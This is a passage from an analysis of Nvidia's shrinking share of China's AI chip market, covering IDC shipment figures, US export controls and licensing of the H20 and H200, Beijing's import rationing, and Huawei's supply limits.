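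IDC's count is hard to reconcile with these accounts. It implies about 1.21 million Nvidia cards in the first half of 2025 and about 990,000 in the second, when Huang said Nvidia was out of China. Nvidia's H20 sales under the August licences totalled about $60 million, which would account for roughly 5,000 of the 990,000 cards.

The same problem appears in the first half of 2026. The H200 sales reported up to 26 July could account for at most 78,000 of IDC's 678,000 cards, even if H200s cost no more than H20s. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) notes that Chinese companies also needed approval to import Nvidia chips that complied with US rules.

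Huang was probably talking only about new, direct sales of advanced data-centre chips. Tom's Hardware interprets the April interview this way, and Nvidia's Hopper figures are consistent with it. This interpretation explains how Huang could say zero while Nvidia was earning billions from Chinese companies. It does not establish what IDC was counting.

IDC's count may include lesser cards, made for gaming and workstations, that buyers use for AI. The Financial Times put such purchases at more than a million, which is about the number of cards that need explaining in the second half of 2025.

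IDC's figures for early 2025 also suggest that it was including products other than the H20 all along. Nvidia's $4.6 billion of H20 sales from late January to late April would be about 400,000 chips, and earlier sales in January might add another 100,000. That leaves some 700,000 of IDC's 1.21 million cards for the half-year unexplained, even though Nvidia could sell the H20 for more than three months of that period.

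The prices are also plausible. The $6 billion that Chinese companies spent with Nvidia between late July 2025 and late January 2026 would pay for 990,000 cards at an average price of up to $6,100. The RTX6000D cost somewhat more than that and grey-market RTX 5090 gaming cards cost much less, so a mixture of cheap cards could fit within the $6 billion. However, that sum also includes other products and excludes cards that Chinese buyers got through foreign distributors.

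IDC has not confirmed any of this, and 凤凰网 reports that Nvidia had not answered a request for comment.

H20s sold to server assemblers before the April 2025 halt could have reached data centres months later. But Nvidia sold only about 400,000 in its last quarter before the halt, so even if all of them arrived after June, they would account for well under half of the 990,000. Arriving that late would also make IDC's count for the first half harder to explain. Most of this stock had presumably run out by 2026.

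IDC's figures could also include smuggled chips, and ABC News mentions several recent smuggling cases as a sign of demand. But smuggling seems too small to explain the 990,000 cards IDC reports for the second half of 2025. Epoch AI's central estimate is 280,000 smuggled chips in all of 2025, or about 140,000 per half-year, and even the top of its range is 751,000 for the whole year.

Late stock and smuggling together could have supplied perhaps 540,000 cards in the second half of 2025, generously assuming that all 400,000 arrived late. That leaves about 450,000 unexplained. For the first half of 2026, about 460,000 remain after subtracting the maximum number of licensed H200s and smuggled chips at the 2025 rate. Lesser cards are the most likely source of the remainder in both periods. They probably make up much more than the remainder, since no account of IDC's report mentions late deliveries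 or smuggled chips.

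## How export controls, Chinese policy and domestic supply moved the shares

US export controls barred Nvidia's strongest chips from China one after another, but until April 2025 Nvidia always had a weaker model to sell instead. Its share fell fastest after that date. The US government later allowed sales again, but the Chinese government held them back. Chinese suppliers grew quickly in the meantime, though not quickly enough to meet demand.

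### US export controls

The US Commerce Department issued its first controls on AI chips in October 2022, and they applied to civilian as well as military buyers. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the inclusion of civilian buyers to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which makes the best commercial AI available to the armed forces. Controls on military buyers alone would therefore have achieved little.

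| Date | US decision | Nvidia chips affected in China | What Nvidia offered next |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on AI chips | A100 and H100 barred | A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Wider definition of a restricted chip | A800 and H800 barred | H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement | H20 halted | RTX6000D workstation card |
| August 2025 | First H20 licences | H20 allowed again | H20, with few buyers |
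| January 2026 | Case-by-case licensing | H200 allowed for approved buyers | H200 |
| November 2026 | Controls on data centres abroad | Advanced chips that Chinese companies rent | RTX PRO 5500, from 2027 |

The 2022 rule restricted chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections, kept most of the computing power, and sold the modified chips as the A800 and H800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticises the rule for relying so heavily on connection speed and for underestimating how much a buyer could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

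The October 2023 rule removed connection speed as a test, according to Access Partnership's *Access Alert*. Nvidia now had to reduce its chips' computing power to sell them in China, so it made the H20. The H20 was much weaker for training but still good at inference, so Nvidia kept a product that Chinese companies wanted.

The licence requirement of April 2025 was more damaging because Nvidia had no comparable replacement for the H20. The RTX6000D, released mid-year, was a workstation card. The US government promised H20 licences in July and issued them in August, but by then customers had had time to look for other suppliers.

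President Trump agreed to H200 sales late in 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, and the Commerce Department changed its licensing policy in January 2026. *The Great Decoupling* (Park, 2026) reports that the new policy covers chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. A B200 scores roughly 2.5 times as much and remains barred.

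H200 sales also carried a 25% tariff. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States on their way to China so that the US government could collect the tariff. Reuters reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

As of late 2026, Nvidia may not sell its Blackwell data-centre chips in China, and the H200 still needs a licence. Since 19 November, the US has also restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million of total processing performance. That is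 about 760 H200s or 300 B200s, so the 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech uses in Indonesia would be far above the limit. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for buyers based in the US. It makes it harder for chip designers without US approval to show a foreign manufacturer that their chips are not restricted AI chips, which could close one way Chinese designers get chips made abroad. *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that China's Commerce Ministry objected that the US had departed from an understanding between the two presidents.

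### Chinese policy

Chinese officials began discouraging purchases of the H20 at about the time the US relented. The internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 over alleged security risks in the chip, which Nvidia denied. In September the regulator reportedly told large internet companies to stop buying the RTX6000D as well. That autumn, officials reportedly ordered state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips.

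Beijing also made domestic chips cheaper to use. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used them. The subsidy helped offset the higher electricity costs of Chinese chips, which need more power than Nvidia's for the same work.

Price as well as official pressure kept Nvidia's sales low in late 2025. 권 (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, reports that Chinese companies avoided the RTX6000D because they thought it too expensive for its performance. They changed their minds as the shortage of computing power worsened. Nvidia has since discontinued the RTX6000D, and the card's price in China has doubled.

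Beijing's role is clearer with the H200, because Chinese companies wanted the chip and had US permission to buy it. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, describes a policy of rationing. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Total approvals might be fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted the companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

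By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Two people familiar with the matter said another 600,000 were being held in Hong Kong until they were allowed into the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Its licensed Hopper sales to China up to late October came to at most $3.3 billion, which would buy fewer than 290,000 chips even at the price of an H20. The sources may have overestimated the stockpile, or much of it may not yet have been counted in Nvidia's sales.

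Chinese buyers were short of H200s. At the end of October, an eight-card server was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than 750,000 yuan, or over $100,000, per card.

The same shortage explains the orders for more than 6 million RTX PRO 5500 cards, which Chinese companies plan to use mainly for inference. These cards comply with US rules, so the immediate limit is Nvidia's production. 권 reports that Nvidia can make at most 3 million for the whole world in 2027, because it is expected to reserve much of its capacity at TSMC for Rubin, its next generation of data-centre chips.

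### The limits of domestic supply

Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks shipped more accelerators in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网. Huawei nearly doubled its shipments, to 572,000, and Cambricon shipped about 100,000.

**Manufacturing.** Huawei relies mainly on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. US controls on chipmaking tools were meant to hold Chinese manufacturers at 14 to 16 nanometres (a smaller number means a more advanced process). Many in Washington were surprised in September 2023, when a Huawei phone turned out to contain a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC.

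SMIC still lacks the best equipment because ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon, cannot sell them to Chinese customers. SMIC can produce 7-nanometre chips with older machines, but this takes more steps and tends to yield fewer usable chips. The tool controls have therefore limited how many AI chips Chinese factories can make, but have not stopped production.

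High-bandwidth memory may be an even tighter limit. The US restricted its sale to China in December 2024, but Huawei had already stockpiled some. Park puts the stockpile at about 13 million memory stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend dies (pieces of silicon), and suggests that Huawei might struggle to make even 1 million chips in 2026 without more foreign memory.

Park's numbers may be unreliable. The article gives Nvidia's 2024 share as 39%, but other accounts of Bernstein's estimates give 66%. Its memory calculation assumes eight stacks per die, but a complete Ascend 910C has eight stacks for its two dies, so the 1.6 million figure probably refers to finished chips rather than dies. The 2026 forecast may also be too low, because Huawei shipped more than half a million chips in the first six months, according to IDC.

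The concern about memory is still reasonable. Huawei shipped about 1.38 million accelerators between January 2025 and June 2026. If most of them used imported memory, little of that imported stock can remain, and further growth will depend on Chinese memory. The Ascend 950PR, which entered mass production in March 2026, already uses Chinese memory, according to Wccftech. Each chip has 128 gigabytes. Huawei planned to start mass-producing the 950DT, a version with 144 gigabytes, in the last quarter of 2026.

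Analysts told the Associated Press that Huawei's Ascend 950 series is roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures, but the result depends heavily on the measure. The 950PR's advertised 2,000 trillion operations a second are for 4-bit numbers, while the H200 does about as many with 8-bit numbers, which are more precise. Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting thousands of them in large clusters.

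Chinese suppliers can sell chips more easily for inference than for training. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told the Global Times that many inference tasks do not need high-end chips, while training the largest models still does. Li (2026) makes the same distinction in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Beijing's import policy also reflects this distinction, since officials offered the H200 for training and favoured domestic chips for inference.

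Nvidia's software adds to its lead in training. Developers have spent years writing code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving a large training system to another chip means rewriting and retesting parts of its code. In September 2026 Huawei said it had moved CANN, its equivalent of CUDA, to open-source development by a wider community, which should make it easier for other companies to fix problems and adapt their models.

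### How much of the fall came from lost Nvidia sales

Nvidia's share can fall because Nvidia sells fewer chips or because its competitors sell more. IDC's figures show roughly how much each contributed between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

| Case | Nvidia cards | Competitors' cards | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.21 million | 0.69 million | 64% |
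| First half of 2026 | 0.68 million | 1.33 million | 34% |
| 2026 with Nvidia's 2025 shipments | 1.21 million | 1.33 million | 48% |
| 2026 with competitors' 2025 shipments | 0.68 million | 0.69 million | 50% |

If Nvidia had shipped as many cards as a year earlier, its share would still have fallen from 64% to about 48%, because its competitors nearly doubled their shipments. Nvidia actually shipped about 530,000 fewer cards, which accounts for the remaining 14 percentage points. Each cause therefore explains about half of the fall, and calculating the effect of Nvidia's loss first gives almost the same split.

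A fall in H20 sales probably explains most of the drop in Nvidia's card sales. Nvidia sold roughly 500,000 H20s in China in the first half of 2025. Its sales of other cards in IDC's count seem to have changed much less.

The calculation makes the weak assumption that competitors would still have sold 1.33 million cards with another 530,000 Nvidia cards on the market. Some buyers surely chose Huawei because they could not get an H20. In the extreme case, every additional Nvidia card would have replaced a competitor's card, the market would have stayed at 2.008 million cards, and Nvidia's share would have been 60%. Its share would probably have been closer to 48%, because demand exceeded supply and most Chinese suppliers could have found other customers.

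Nvidia's share fell because its own sales dropped and its competitors grew, and US policy was only partly responsible for each. The US stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, but Chinese pressure helped keep them low after August. Export controls contributed to competitors' growth by giving Chinese companies a reason to order from Huawei and adapt their software to its chips.

### Whether the controls helped Chinese chipmakers

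Jensen Huang argued for years that export controls were giving the Chinese market to Huawei. 凤凰网 reports that he complained they had forced Nvidia to give up a $50 billion market. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding it was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. Part of his argument is that Huawei can spend its new income on better chips, and that developers who learn to use them may not return to Nvidia. Xiang similarly thinks Nvidia could face tougher competition in China even if the US later eases its rules.

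Defenders of the controls answer that Beijing wanted to replace foreign chips anyway. They also care less about market share than about China's computing power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that H200 sales give China high-end chips it could not otherwise obtain, and so help it develop better frontier models.

China's ambition to make its own chips predates the US controls on AI chips, as defenders of the controls argue. Beijing set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before the first US controls on AI chips. However, some of the ambition was a response to earlier US controls. The US began cutting Huawei off from American technology in 2019, and ABC News dates Chinese chipmakers' rush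 towards self-sufficiency from that year.

Chinese suppliers won little of the market through ambition alone. Bernstein put their share at only about 17% in 2023. By IDC's count, Nvidia's share fell 17 percentage points in the second half of 2025, after the H20 went off sale. This timing supports Huang, since Chinese companies kept buying Nvidia's chips as long as it had a good one to sell them.

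Events after August 2025 are better evidence for defenders of the controls. If US rules had been the only obstacle, Nvidia's sales should have recovered once Washington issued licences, but H20 orders stayed small and Beijing rationed the H200. Huang could reply that Beijing might have been more open to Nvidia's chips if the US had never shown how suddenly it could stop supplies. The events don't rule that out, but they suggest that lifting the controls now would not restore Nvidia's old share.

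The $50 billion market Huang described also overstates what Huawei has gained so far. Huawei is expected to earn $12 billion or less from AI chips in 2026, under a quarter of that market. All Chinese suppliers together have less than half, based on a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $21 billion that Wccftech cites. Much of the rest is probably unmet demand, because the price of an H200 server would be unlikely to have tripled if Huawei had filled the gap.

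This fits the defenders' point about computing power. An H200 has about the same arithmetic power as an H100, so 600,000 of them would provide about 600,000 H100-equivalents, more than the 530,000 that Epoch AI estimates for all the Ascend chips of 2025. Keeping the H200s in Hong Kong raises the domestic share and leaves Chinese companies with less computing power, though in this case Beijing is the one keeping them out.

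The November US rule on data centres abroad could have a similar effect. By ChinaTalk's estimates, if Chinese companies lost all the chips they rent abroad, their total computing power would fall by more than a third, and the domestic share of it would rise from 32% to 50% with no increase in the number of Chinese chips.

The shortage may not last. Rhodium Group's *all in* described the October 2023 rules as a bet that time and innovation were on America's side while China tried to replace US technology faster. Morgan Stanley now expects Chinese suppliers to have 86% of a $67 billion domestic market by 2030. If they reach that share with competitive chips, Huang's warning will look much stronger than it does on the 2026 figures. To get there, Chinese suppliers will have to make far more chips and memory without the best foreign tools.
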